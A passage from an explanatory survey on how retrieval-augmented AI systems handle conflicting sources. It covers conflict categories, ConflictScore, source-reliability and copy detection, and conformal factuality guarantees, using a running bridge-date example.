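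A better test would check for both kinds of behaviour. The tester first rewords the question while keeping the pages fixed, and counts how often the answer stays the same. The tester then keeps the question fixed, replaces 1913 with 1931 in all the saved pages, and counts how often the answer changes to 1931. A generator that ignores its pages and always answers 1913 from memory would score perfectly on the first count and zero on the second. The model qwen3-8b sometimes failed in this way when Walters and colleagues pasted the right page into its input.

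## What a truthful answer is when the sources conflict

Replacing 1913 with 1931 on every saved page shows whether a generator follows its pages, but not what it should do when the pages disagree. In the bridge example, seven pages give 1913 and three give 1931, so no answer can agree with all of them. When retrieved documents give incompatible answers to the question, as they do here, there is a source conflict, and the best response depends on why they disagree.

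### Kinds of conflict and the answer each one calls for

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted search results into five categories and defined what a good answer does in each. They took 458 questions from existing sets that tend to produce disagreement and paired each with about nine Google results. Two annotators labelled each question independently and settled their differences by discussion, then a third reviewed the label.

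| Category | Example | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Gives the answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Reports the disagreement and summarises each side neutrally | 115 |
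| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Gives the latest figure, and may mention older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the inaccurate pages | 5 |

To separate complementary information from conflicting opinions, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. They often needed more than the search engine's snippets to decide. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory, but the full articles showed that the dates were for different events in the company's history. A system that answers from snippets alone, as GPT-5.6 Luna often did, may find conflicts that don't exist.

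Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, and they suggest this is because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. Their method may also have missed some cases, because the annotators took the correct answer from the search results. If all the pages shared an error, the annotators would probably have chosen "no conflict" and recorded the error as the correct answer. The researchers also warn that they selected the questions, so the counts don't measure how common each kind of conflict is on the web.

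The researchers then gave the questions and search results to several models from 2024 and 2025, and used another language model to judge whether each response treated the conflict as expected. (The judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 responses.) Without special instructions, 59–68% of responses did. The same responses scored much higher on the usual measures. When a question had a single right answer, 87–92% of responses included it, and the cited pages supported over 90% of the factual sentences. For example, one response about *Prison Break* correctly stated that season 5 premiered on 4 April 2017, then added that it was released on 30 May. A page supported each sentence, but the second date was wrong.

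Telling the models which category applied raised the share of suitable responses by 24 percentage points on average. Having them predict the category first raised it by only 9 points, and even the best model predicted the category correctly just 65% of the time. The gains varied by category. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, being told the category raised the share from 36% to 88% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74% to 80% on outdated information and misinformation combined. The smaller gain makes sense, because a model told that some page is wrong still has to work out which one.

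### When to pick a date, report both or decline

A system that finds seven pages giving 1913 and three giving 1931 can pick one year, report both or decline to answer. The table shows how each choice would fare under four possible causes of the disagreement.

| Why the pages disagree | Picks one year | Reports both | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pages copy a typing error, and one of the others reproduces the programme from the opening day in 1931 | Right, if it picks 1931 | Wrong, because it presents an error as a serious alternative | Wrong, because the evidence settles the question |
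| Trains crossed from 1913 and cars from 1931 | Wrong, because it leaves out a true answer | Right, if it explains which is which | Wrong, because the pages answer the question |
| Historians disagree about whether a ceremony on the unfinished bridge in 1913 counts as the opening | Wrong, because it takes a side without saying so | Right | Wrong, because it hides the disagreement |
| Nothing on the pages explains the difference | Wrong, even if the guess is lucky | Right, if it adds that it can't tell which is correct | Right, if the user needs a date to rely on |

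The answer "Seven pages give 1913 and three give 1931" is literally true in all four cases, but many readers would take it as strong evidence for 1913, and in the first case that would leave them with a false belief. Declining to answer is also truthful in the sense that Evans and colleagues define, since it states nothing false. But a system that declined whenever its pages differed would have declined on 297 of the 458 questions that Cattan and colleagues collected, and all of those questions have a good answer.

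Grading against an answer key doesn't always separate these cases either. If nothing on the pages explains why they disagree and the system happens to guess 1931, it gets full marks for an answer it had no good reason to give.

### When one answer has more pages behind it

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests models on several kinds of conflict at once. Its dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions about names shared by more than one person or thing. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963, and Michael Jordan the professor in 1956. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three passages. The researchers added up to two passages in which they had replaced the right answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant passages. A response is correct only if it includes all the valid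 answers and none of the false ones.

They compared the usual approach, which puts all the passages into one prompt, with a method that they call a debate:

1. Each passage goes to a separate copy of the language model, called an agent, which answers from that passage alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, combines these answers into one and explains its reasoning.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation and may revise its own answer.
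4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no agent changes its answer, up to a maximum of three rounds.

The table shows the share of correct responses on RAMDocs and on 1,000 questions from FaithEval, where each question has one right answer but some passages contain subtle errors.

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
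| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

Debate helped most on FaithEval, but for Llama much of the gain came before the agents exchanged views. A single round, in which the agents answer separately and the aggregator combines the results, already scored 37.8%. Reading the passages one at a time therefore accounts for about 10 of the 16 points gained. GPT-4o-mini answered 31.0% of the FaithEval questions correctly from memory. It did worse than that with all the passages in one prompt, but better with debate.

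Wang and colleagues also varied how many passages supported each answer, using Llama. In the first experiment, 200 questions had two valid answers and no false passages. One answer always had a single supporting passage, while the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the score of the one-prompt approach fell by up to 8%, and debate reduced this loss. The researchers attributed the loss to the model's tendency to drop the answer with less support.

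In the second experiment, one passage supported each of two valid answers, and the researchers added one to three passages with a false answer. The scores of the one-prompt approach and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. Astute RAG groups passages that agree and answers from the group that seems most reliable. Debate's score also fell, but it was still the highest.

This second experiment is closer to the bridge example, in which seven agents would start with 1913 and three with 1931. Debate probably wouldn't help much there. According to Wang and colleagues, debate removes a false answer when its agent can't defend it. But a copied typing error may appear on a page that is otherwise accurate and well written, so an agent could defend 1913 as easily as 1931. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may detect more clues, but only if the pages contain any.

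### Scoring how an answer treats a conflict

Common measures of support can't detect these failures, because they count a claim as supported if any page supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare every claim with every page instead:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim and each page, a language model decides whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A page that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
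3. If D⁺ is the number of pages that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it, the two scores are

CS-C = share of claims for which D⁺ and D⁻ are both above zero,

CS-R = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻).

Lower scores are better on both. The table shows what three one-claim answers about the bridge would get.

| Answer | D⁺ | D⁻ | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1913." | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
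| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| "Most sources give 1913, but some give 1931." | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true answer gets the worst score, because ConflictScore measures whether an answer acknowledges the conflict, not whether it is right. If all ten pages gave 1913, the answer 1913 would get a perfect 0 on both measures. The answer 1931 would get a CS-R of 1 but a CS-C of 0, because a claim that no page supports doesn't count as conflicting.

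The scores also depend on how the model divides the answer into claims. If a system adds four undisputed facts to "The bridge opened in 1913", its CS-C falls from 1 to 0.2. Splitting a balanced sentence into "Some sources give 1913" and "Some sources give 1931" could raise CS-C, because the pages might then contradict each half.

Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened when they asked GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B to write reports on 100 contested topics. About half of the claims conflicted. Asking the models to hedge lowered CS-C by at most 0.02, and the most detailed instructions raised it for Qwen3.

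Judging whether a given page contradicts a given claim seems fairly easy for current models. On 2,293 claims with known labels, ConflictScore with Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether there was a conflict 93% of the time, and it found 90% of the conflicts. Finding a contradiction that nobody has pointed out may be harder. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gave models whole sets of documents and asked whether they contained a contradiction. With a simple prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 90% of the time when it reported one, but it found only 30% of them. Claude 3 Sonnet is about two years older than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the comparison is loose. ConflictScore also needs more computation, since an answer with ten claims and ten pages requires 100 judgements.

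Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could make answers more truthful. They used a version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses between two answers. The model received ten Google results for each question, under three conditions:

| Model | Search results only | Control | Conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
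| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

In the control condition, the prompt also told the model to watch for contradictions between the documents, think critically and choose the most reliable answer. The model got no scores and only one attempt. In the feedback condition, the model first answered without these instructions, then received its answer with the conflicting evidence that ConflictScore had found, and answered again.

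Gemini's accuracy rose by 4.1 points with feedback and by 1.9 points in the control, which had no feedback, so the control accounted for nearly half of the gain. For the other models, it accounted for between a quarter and two thirds.

The conflict scores may not account for all of the remaining gain, since the feedback condition also gave the model a second attempt and more detailed instructions. These included considering how recent and credible each source was, and not simply agreeing with the majority. To isolate the effect of the scores, the researchers would need another control with the same second attempt and instructions but no information about the conflicts.

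Feedback corrected more answers than it made wrong, though. ConflictScore found conflicts in 221 of Gemini's first answers. On the second attempt, Gemini corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of the 171 right ones to wrong ones. In one example of a right answer turning wrong, a model first chose the reference answer, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing as illegal.

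González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, run checks at three stages. They first check the whole document collection. A language model extracts facts such as (bridge, opening year, 1913) and notes which document each came from. An item is in conflict if two documents give different values for it, and the score is the share of items without a conflict. They average this with a score for how well written and complete the documents are. Next, they measure how similar the retrieved passages are to the question. Finally, a language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the question and the passages, including whether any passage contradicts it.

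They tested this on four collections that they built for the purpose, and put the same 25 questions to each:

| Collection | Documents | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 0.98 |
| Clean documents plus versions with false values | 10 | 0.88 |
| Badly structured versions | 5 | 0.93 |
| Clean, false, badly structured, and both false and badly structured | 20 | 0.92 |

The collection with false values had the lowest average answer score but the highest average similarity between questions and passages. Similarity measures whether a passage is about the right topic, so a passage that gives the speed of light as 250,000 km/s can rank as highly as one with the correct value.

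In that collection, four answers matched the reference answer but scored only 0.41, because another retrieved passage contradicted them. One correctly dated Louis XVI's execution to 21 January 1793, but a second passage gave 28 January. The others were about the speed of light, the height of Aconcagua and how long patients should take statins. A reviewer can learn from such a score that the sources disagree, and the accompanying explanation identifies the competing statement. But a reviewer who treated a low score as a sign of error would have rejected four correct answers. In the bridge example, 1931 and 1913 would both lose points, because each conflicts with some passage.

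The evidence for the framework is limited. González and Díaz both work for Mentomy AI, which sells the platform they ran the experiments on. One person, apparently an author, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The same model, Mistral Small 4, wrote and scored the answers, and the researchers ran each question only once per collection. They state that the framework "does not certify factual truth".

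### Why counting pages misleads

The number of pages that give an answer may show only how often people have copied it. In the first section, a system that treated the ten pages as independent witnesses, each right four times in five, put odds of 256 to 1 on 1913. If it knew that the seven pages for 1913 were copies of one another, it would count them as a single witness. The three pages for 1931 would then outnumber that witness by two, and the odds would be 4² = 16 to 1 on 1931.

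To make this correction, a developer has to estimate how reliable each source is and which sources copy from others. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) propose a method called RA-RAG that estimates reliability without an answer key. A source can be anything from a news site to a single social media account. The method works as follows:

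1. The system generates fact-checking questions from the documents and answers each one several times, using one source at a time. It discards answers that the source's documents do not support.
2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the highest total weight wins.
3. The estimated reliability w of a source is the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
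4. With N sources, the new weight of each source is v = N·w − 1. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new weights until they settle.

Suppose two of five sources end up with a reliability of 0.9 and the other three with 0.4. Their weights are 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5 and 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. If the two more reliable sources give 1931 and the other three give 1913, then 1931 wins by 7 to 3. Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG did better than ordinary retrieval in simulations where sources differed in reliability. In one kind of simulation, each source was right with probability 0.9 or 0.1.

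However, the method does not check for copying, which can make it rate less accurate websites as more reliable. Suppose seven of ten websites reprint the same directory of bridges, which is right on three of five questions, while the other three websites are right on all five. The seven always agree, so they win every vote and get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 9. The three better websites match the winners on only three of the five questions, so they get a reliability of 0.6 and a weight of 5. On the next question where the two groups disagree, the directory wins by 63 to 15, a wider margin than the 7 to 3 of a simple count. Voting is also a defence against planted pages, but it again assumes that most of the voters are independent and right.

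Researchers in truth discovery, the problem of finding the true values when databases disagree, have studied how to detect copying. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava used the fact that a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared truth. Two independent websites may both give the right date, but they would rarely give the same wrong one.

A shared error can be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose two websites each get 20% of dates wrong, and each date has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sites are independent, they share a wrong date 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.4% of the time. If one copies 80% of its dates from the other, they share a wrong date about 16% of the time, so one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. They share a correct date 64% of the time without copying and 77% with it,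 so one shared correct date multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

Typing errors are weaker evidence, because some are common. If only two wrong years were at all likely, independent websites would share an error 2% of the time, and the factor would fall from 40 to about 8.

Once the system has detected copying, it can reduce the weight of the copies. Suppose one of the seven pages is the original and each of the other six has a 20% chance of having checked the year independently. The seven pages together count as 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 votes, so three independent pages that give 1931 would outvote them.

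However, the system must know that 1913 is wrong before it can use the agreement on 1913 as evidence of a shared error. It can estimate the true values and the copying together, revising each in light of the other, but it may settle on the wrong answer if the copies dominate at the start. Evidence from other questions would help. For example, if the seven websites also misspelled the designer's name in the same way, the system would have a reason to discount their agreement on the year. Finding such patterns requires data on how the websites answer many questions, which a system can't get from the ten results of one search.

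### Telling the model which sources to trust

Developers can also use human ratings. Ge, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT to test whether this helps (*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, 2025). They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and retrieved up to ten Google results for it. GPT-4 found 611 claims with pages on both sides, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed about whether the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over comments by President Macron.

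The researchers took descriptions of each source from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. They tried using them at three stages:

- **Filtering.** Dropping pages from sources with low ratings changed accuracy by less than one point.
- **Ranking.** Moving credible sources up the ranking lowered accuracy for all three models, perhaps because the most credible page is not always the most relevant.
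- **Answering.** Placing the description beside each passage raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 points when the models answered directly. When a language model wrote descriptions for the unrated sources as well, the gain was between 0.7 and 4.9 points.

On the 611 claims, the paper claims a gain of 10 points for Llama 3.1 in F1, a score that gives true and false claims equal weight. But the published results show that the descriptions add only about 3 points when the model answers directly. When it reasons step by step first, the ratings barely change accuracy (77.6% to 78.1%) or F1 (68.5 to 68.3).

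Accuracy is also misleading here, because 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Majority voting across passages scored about the same for all three models, but its F1 was very low because it answered "no" to nearly everything. Four language-technology researchers also struggled, judging a sample of the claims correctly about half the time, with or without the source descriptions.

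One objection is that ranking sources by trust lets whoever assigns the ratings settle contested questions by fiat. For example, a system could give a confident answer about whether fasting helps people with diabetes simply because someone had rated one side's websites higher.

Raters also disagree. CONFACT's annotators trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Ge and colleagues warn that strict filtering can also remove the evidence needed to recognise a misleading claim. Estimating reliability from agreement between sources, as RA-RAG does, does not avoid the problem, because a source that is right when most others are wrong loses weight.

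Rating sources can favour one side, but so does treating all pages equally, because that gives more weight to whoever publishes the most. Ratings don't have to be arbitrary, because a developer can check how often a source has been right on questions with known answers and use that record only for questions of the same kind. A county archive with a good record on dates deserves more weight on the year a bridge opened, but that record is little help in judging whether the bridge was worth building.

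The system can also explain why it discounts some pages instead of silently dropping them. It could answer, "Probably 1931, according to the county archive and two other sources. Seven pages give 1913, but they appear to copy one directory." A reader who distrusts the archive can then reject the conclusion.

This reply works well for questions like the bridge's opening year, where everyone agrees that there is one right answer. It works less well when people disagree about whether a question is still open. Someone then has to decide whether a minority view in medicine, for example, is a research finding or misinformation, and the categories of Cattan and colleagues require the system to report it in the first case and ignore it in the second. A system that wrongly treats a settled question as open gives a false claim equal standing with a true one, while the opposite mistake hides a real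 disagreement.

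## Statistical guarantees set with checked examples

A user can't tell from a warning score of 0.35 how often claims with that score are false. A developer has to check some answers to find out, and a few dozen can be enough for a formal guarantee about later ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes deleting the least certain claims from each answer, so that what remains is true with a probability that the developer chooses. This method, conformal factuality, is named after conformal prediction, a statistical technique that can provide guarantees for any prediction system without assumptions about how the system works.

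### From claim scores to a threshold

The developer needs a calibration set, which is a set of questions with checked answers, and a permitted error level α, such as 10%. The method works as follows:

1. The system answers every calibration question, and a language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scorer gives each claim a number, ideally a higher one if the claim is true.
3. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, decides whether each claim is true.
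4. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
5. The developer sorts the n thresholds and takes the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. After release, the system deletes every claim that scores no higher than this threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into an answer.

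In an invented example of step 4, a calibration question about a tunnel produces five claims.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The tunnel opened in 1902 | 0.92 | true |
| It is 2 km long | 0.81 | true |
| Hale designed it | 0.74 | false |
| It has two tracks | 0.55 | true |
| It closed in 1960 | 0.30 | false |

The threshold for this question is 0.74. It leaves two true claims but also removes a third, about the tracks. An answer with no false claims needs no deletions, so its threshold is below every score.

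The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim in a new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. This means that someone could shuffle them together without changing their joint distribution, so that nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones except that it came later. The premise holds if the developer draws the calibration questions at random from those that users ask, and then leaves the system and the scorer alone. It fails if the developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about medicine.

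Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval. They scored claims by asking the model how confident it was and by using a method similar to SelfCheckGPT, which gave higher scores to claims that recurred across samples. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% on short biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, and the answers kept most of their original claims.

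### The arithmetic with 50 calibration questions

With 50 questions and a 10% error level, k = ⌈51 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈45.9⌉ = 46, so the developer uses the 46th smallest of the 50 thresholds. The new question's own threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51 among all 51 thresholds. If its rank is 46 or lower, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer. The probability of this is 46/51, or 90.2%.

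| Permitted error | 51 × (1 − α) | Threshold used | Probability that no false claim remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.90 | 46th smallest | 90.2% |
| 5% | 48.45 | 49th smallest | 96.1% |
| 2% | 49.98 | 50th smallest | 98.0% |
| 1% | 50.49 | 51st smallest, which does not exist | 100%, because every claim goes |

With 50 checked questions, no finite threshold exists at the 1% level, so the system deletes every claim from every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem therefore requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of checked questions. For 50 questions, that is about 2%. A developer who wants 1% needs at least 99 questions, and even then the threshold will be the highest score that any false claim received in the 99 answers, so a single high-scoring false claim would determine how much the system deletes from every later answer.

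The guarantee does not depend on how good the scorer is. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but many false claims would score high, so the threshold would be high and few claims would pass it.

Stable errors cause the same problem for a scorer that relies on repeated sampling, since a false claim that appears in every sample gets the maximum score. At the 10% level, four of the 50 calibration answers can contain such a claim without affecting the threshold. A fifth would raise the 46th smallest threshold to the maximum score, and the system would delete every claim.

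### An average over questions

The 90% guarantee applies to the long run of answers rather than to each one, so a user who reads "The bridge opened in 1913" in a filtered answer can't conclude that this claim has a 90% chance of being true.

One reason is that some kinds of question are harder than others. If 80% of questions are about well-known subjects and 95% of those answers are fully true, only 70% of the other answers need to be fully true for the average to be 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found such a gap when they applied conformal factuality, with a substantially lower probability of a correct answer for subjects likely to be underrepresented.

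The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 50 questions and a 10% error level, and assuming that no two thresholds are equal, about one set in nine will by chance produce a threshold that leaves fewer than 85% of later answers fully true. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, who applied this family of methods to retrieval-augmented systems, used a guarantee that allows for an unlucky set. They leave the answers as they are and certify an upper limit on the system's average "generation risk", a number between 0 and 1 for each answer. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. If N calibration questions have an average risk of R, one valid limit is the number b above R for which

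R·ln(R/b) + (1 − R)·ln((1 − R)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N.

Kang and colleagues take the smaller of this limit and a second one based on the binomial distribution. For an average risk of 0.10 on 50 questions, and δ = 5%, the two limits are 0.234 and 0.226, so the certified upper limit on the average risk would be about 0.23. The certificate applies to one configuration of the system, such as a given number of retrieved examples.

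The usual measure of risk in these guarantees is 1 − ROUGE, where ROUGE scores word overlap with a reference text. This is a poor measure of truth for short factual answers. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1931," then under a common version of ROUGE the false answer "The bridge opened in 1913" has a risk of 0.2, because four of its five words match, while the true answer "1931" has a risk of 0.67. The system also produces several answers to each question, and only the one closest to the reference counts, so a set that contained both years would have a risk of zero if one answer matched the reference word for word.

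Kang and colleagues also extend the certificate to later questions that differ from the calibration questions, but only if the developer can put a limit on how much they differ.

### What the labeller accepts

"True" in these guarantees means that the labeller accepted the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct answer as one that follows from a chosen reference, such as a Wikipedia page or "all facts accessible via Google". They note that the guarantee holds for any definition of "follows from", whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact-checker.

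*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the requirement for single claims: each remaining claim must follow from the claims that make up the ground truth. When claims are judged one at a time, deleting one can leave another without its context. If the system deletes a bridge's opening year, the next claim, "it was then the longest in the country", may be true, but the reader can't tell when "then" was.

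For retrieval-augmented systems, the reference is often a document, so the guarantee is about whether that document supports a claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to label claims. Their instructions for questions without an answer key define a true claim as one "well-supported by the reference text". To check the model's labels, they had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

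Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is as good a labeller as a person. But a 95% guarantee then refers to labels that a careful reader would dispute about a quarter of the time, so such a reader could fully accept well under 95% of the answers.

### Strict targets and empty answers

Chen and colleagues carried out the most thorough test so far of conformal factuality for retrieval-augmented systems. They assumed a perfect retriever, so the generator always received a reference from which the right answer could be worked out. This let them study the filter without the retriever's mistakes. They used three datasets:

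- **FActScore** asks for a short biography of each of 601 people, with the person's Wikipedia page as the reference.
- **MATH** contains competition problems. For each one, gpt-5-nano wrote the reference, a summary of the knowledge that the problem requires.
- **Natural Questions** contains real search queries. The reference is a long passage that includes the answer.

The references helped all the models, including 13 open-weight ones with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. With the Wikipedia page in its input, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of less well-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

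Conformal filters are usually judged by the share of answers with no false claim, so an empty answer counts as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often any claim survived filtering and how often the surviving claims were enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter kept few true claims whichever scorer it used, and many answers were empty or nearly empty even though the reference contained the information the user wanted.

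A better scorer would leave more of each answer, but larger models were not reliably better scorers. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as those with 32 billion. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another matched or beat the language models. The paper reports that this small model used more than 100 times less computation, but the paper's estimates for a single pass give about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b. Some of the language-model scorers answered five times and averaged the results, which would widen the gap.

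### When calibration stops matching use

Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability. In one test, they calibrated the filter on 50 human-labelled GPT-4 claims from Mohri and Hashimoto's work and applied it to the answers of small open-weight models. For comparison, they calibrated it on 50 questions that the same small models had answered. When they calibrated the filter on the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully true answers often fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on the mathematics problems.

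Some scorers still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the answers, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they missed it with Llama 3.2 or SmolLM2. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled the rest, so different standards of truth may explain part of the shortfall. In practice, changing either the generator or the labeller would break the guarantee, so a developer who replaces the generator has to calibrate again.

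Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. To make the false claims convincing, gpt-5-nano altered each claim, and the altered version was kept only if the model judged that it might have written it itself. The share of fully true answers dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose, and on the mathematics problems it dropped quickly even at 10%. This is what we would expect from a scorer that can't tell the substitutes from the originals. If an answer keeps five claims and each has an independent 10% chance of being a substitute, the whole answer is true only about 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

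The researchers also tried adding false claims to the calibration set. With 25% false claims in the test answers, results fell below the target when the calibration set contained 10% false claims, but met it at 25% or 50%. Those higher shares also raised the threshold and led to many more empty answers, especially on the mathematics problems. A developer would also have to know in advance roughly how many convincing false claims to expect.

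All of this assumed that the retriever had found the right text. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) applied a conformal threshold to the retrieved passages instead of the claims, so that the generator would receive only passages that probably came from the right document. With a 90% target, about 90% of questions should have at least one passage above the threshold. The figure was 91.1% on Natural Questions, but only 75.8% on FinQA and 61.4% on TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions.

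The researchers attribute this to the retriever, a keyword search that often failed to place the right passage among its first ten results. They set the threshold using only right passages that the search found, so the threshold did not account for questions where the search found none. On the two financial sets, the filter also lowered the share of answers that a judging model accepted, from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA. On other sets, where the search worked well, filtering raised this share by up to about six percentage points. Geissler and colleagues suggest measuring how often any passage passes the threshold before relying on the guarantee.

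### Systems that search several times

Some questions require more than one search, which is called multi-hop retrieval. To find out when the designer of a bridge died, for example, a system must first find out who designed it. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested conformal factuality on a system that searches up to three times and rewrites its query after each search. They kept the guarantee the same and counted a claim as true if a language model judged that the evidence supported it.

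Their scorer, which they took from a 2025 method called Conformal-RAG, compares texts by meaning. For a question x and a claim c, the score is the largest value over all retrieved documents d of

sim(x, d) × sim(c, d),

or zero if every product is negative, where sim is the similarity between two texts. A claim scores highly if some document is both relevant to the question and similar to the claim. The date in a claim makes little difference to its similarity, so 1913 and 1931 would get almost the same score from any page about the bridge.

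Rehman and Yeh tested two generators, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), on 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They randomly split each group of 60 into 30 calibration and 30 test questions, and repeated the split 100 times. Without filtering, the evidence fully supported 56–76% of answers. With a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% of answers counted as fully supported.

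These results are a weak test of the guarantee, because random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable and the result was almost bound to be close to the target. With 30 calibration questions, the 95% target means using the largest of the 30 thresholds, which should succeed 30/31 = 96.8% of the time. The results are more informative about how much the filter removed. At the 95% target, it kept only 4–31% of claims, and only 10–51% of answers still contained any.

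A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), turned to agentic retrieval, in which a language model decides after each search whether to search again or stop. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1, again with at most three searches. The table compares a lenient target with a strict one for some of the combinations in the two studies. The last two columns leave out empty answers.

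| Retrieval and generator | Questions | Non-empty answers, 80% → 95% target | Fully supported among non-empty, 80% → 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 64.6% → 9.7% | 70.3% → 71.7% |
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 | Natural Questions | 92.8% → 31.9% | 79.8% → 92.6% |
| Agentic, GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 79.3% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 89.1% |
| Agentic, Llama 3.1 | Natural Questions | 82.5% → 21.0% | 77.5% → 91.5% |
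| Agentic, GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 98.5% → 51.2% | 85.7% → 95.6% |

In the first row, the stricter target removed most of the system's answers and barely improved the rest. Over 96% of all answers counted as fully supported, mainly because over 90% were empty. The 71.7% for non-empty answers is an average over the 100 splits, and the overall totals imply a lower figure, about 63%. In the other rows, the filter selected better answers, but GPT-6 Luna returned nothing for half of the trivia questions and five in six of the Natural Questions.

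Rehman and Yeh express the problem as an equation. If N is the event that at least one claim remains, and S the event that all remaining claims have support, then

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) · P(S given N).

Conformal factuality's guarantee applies to P(S), but not to the last term, P(S given N), which is the probability that matters to a user who has an answer in hand.

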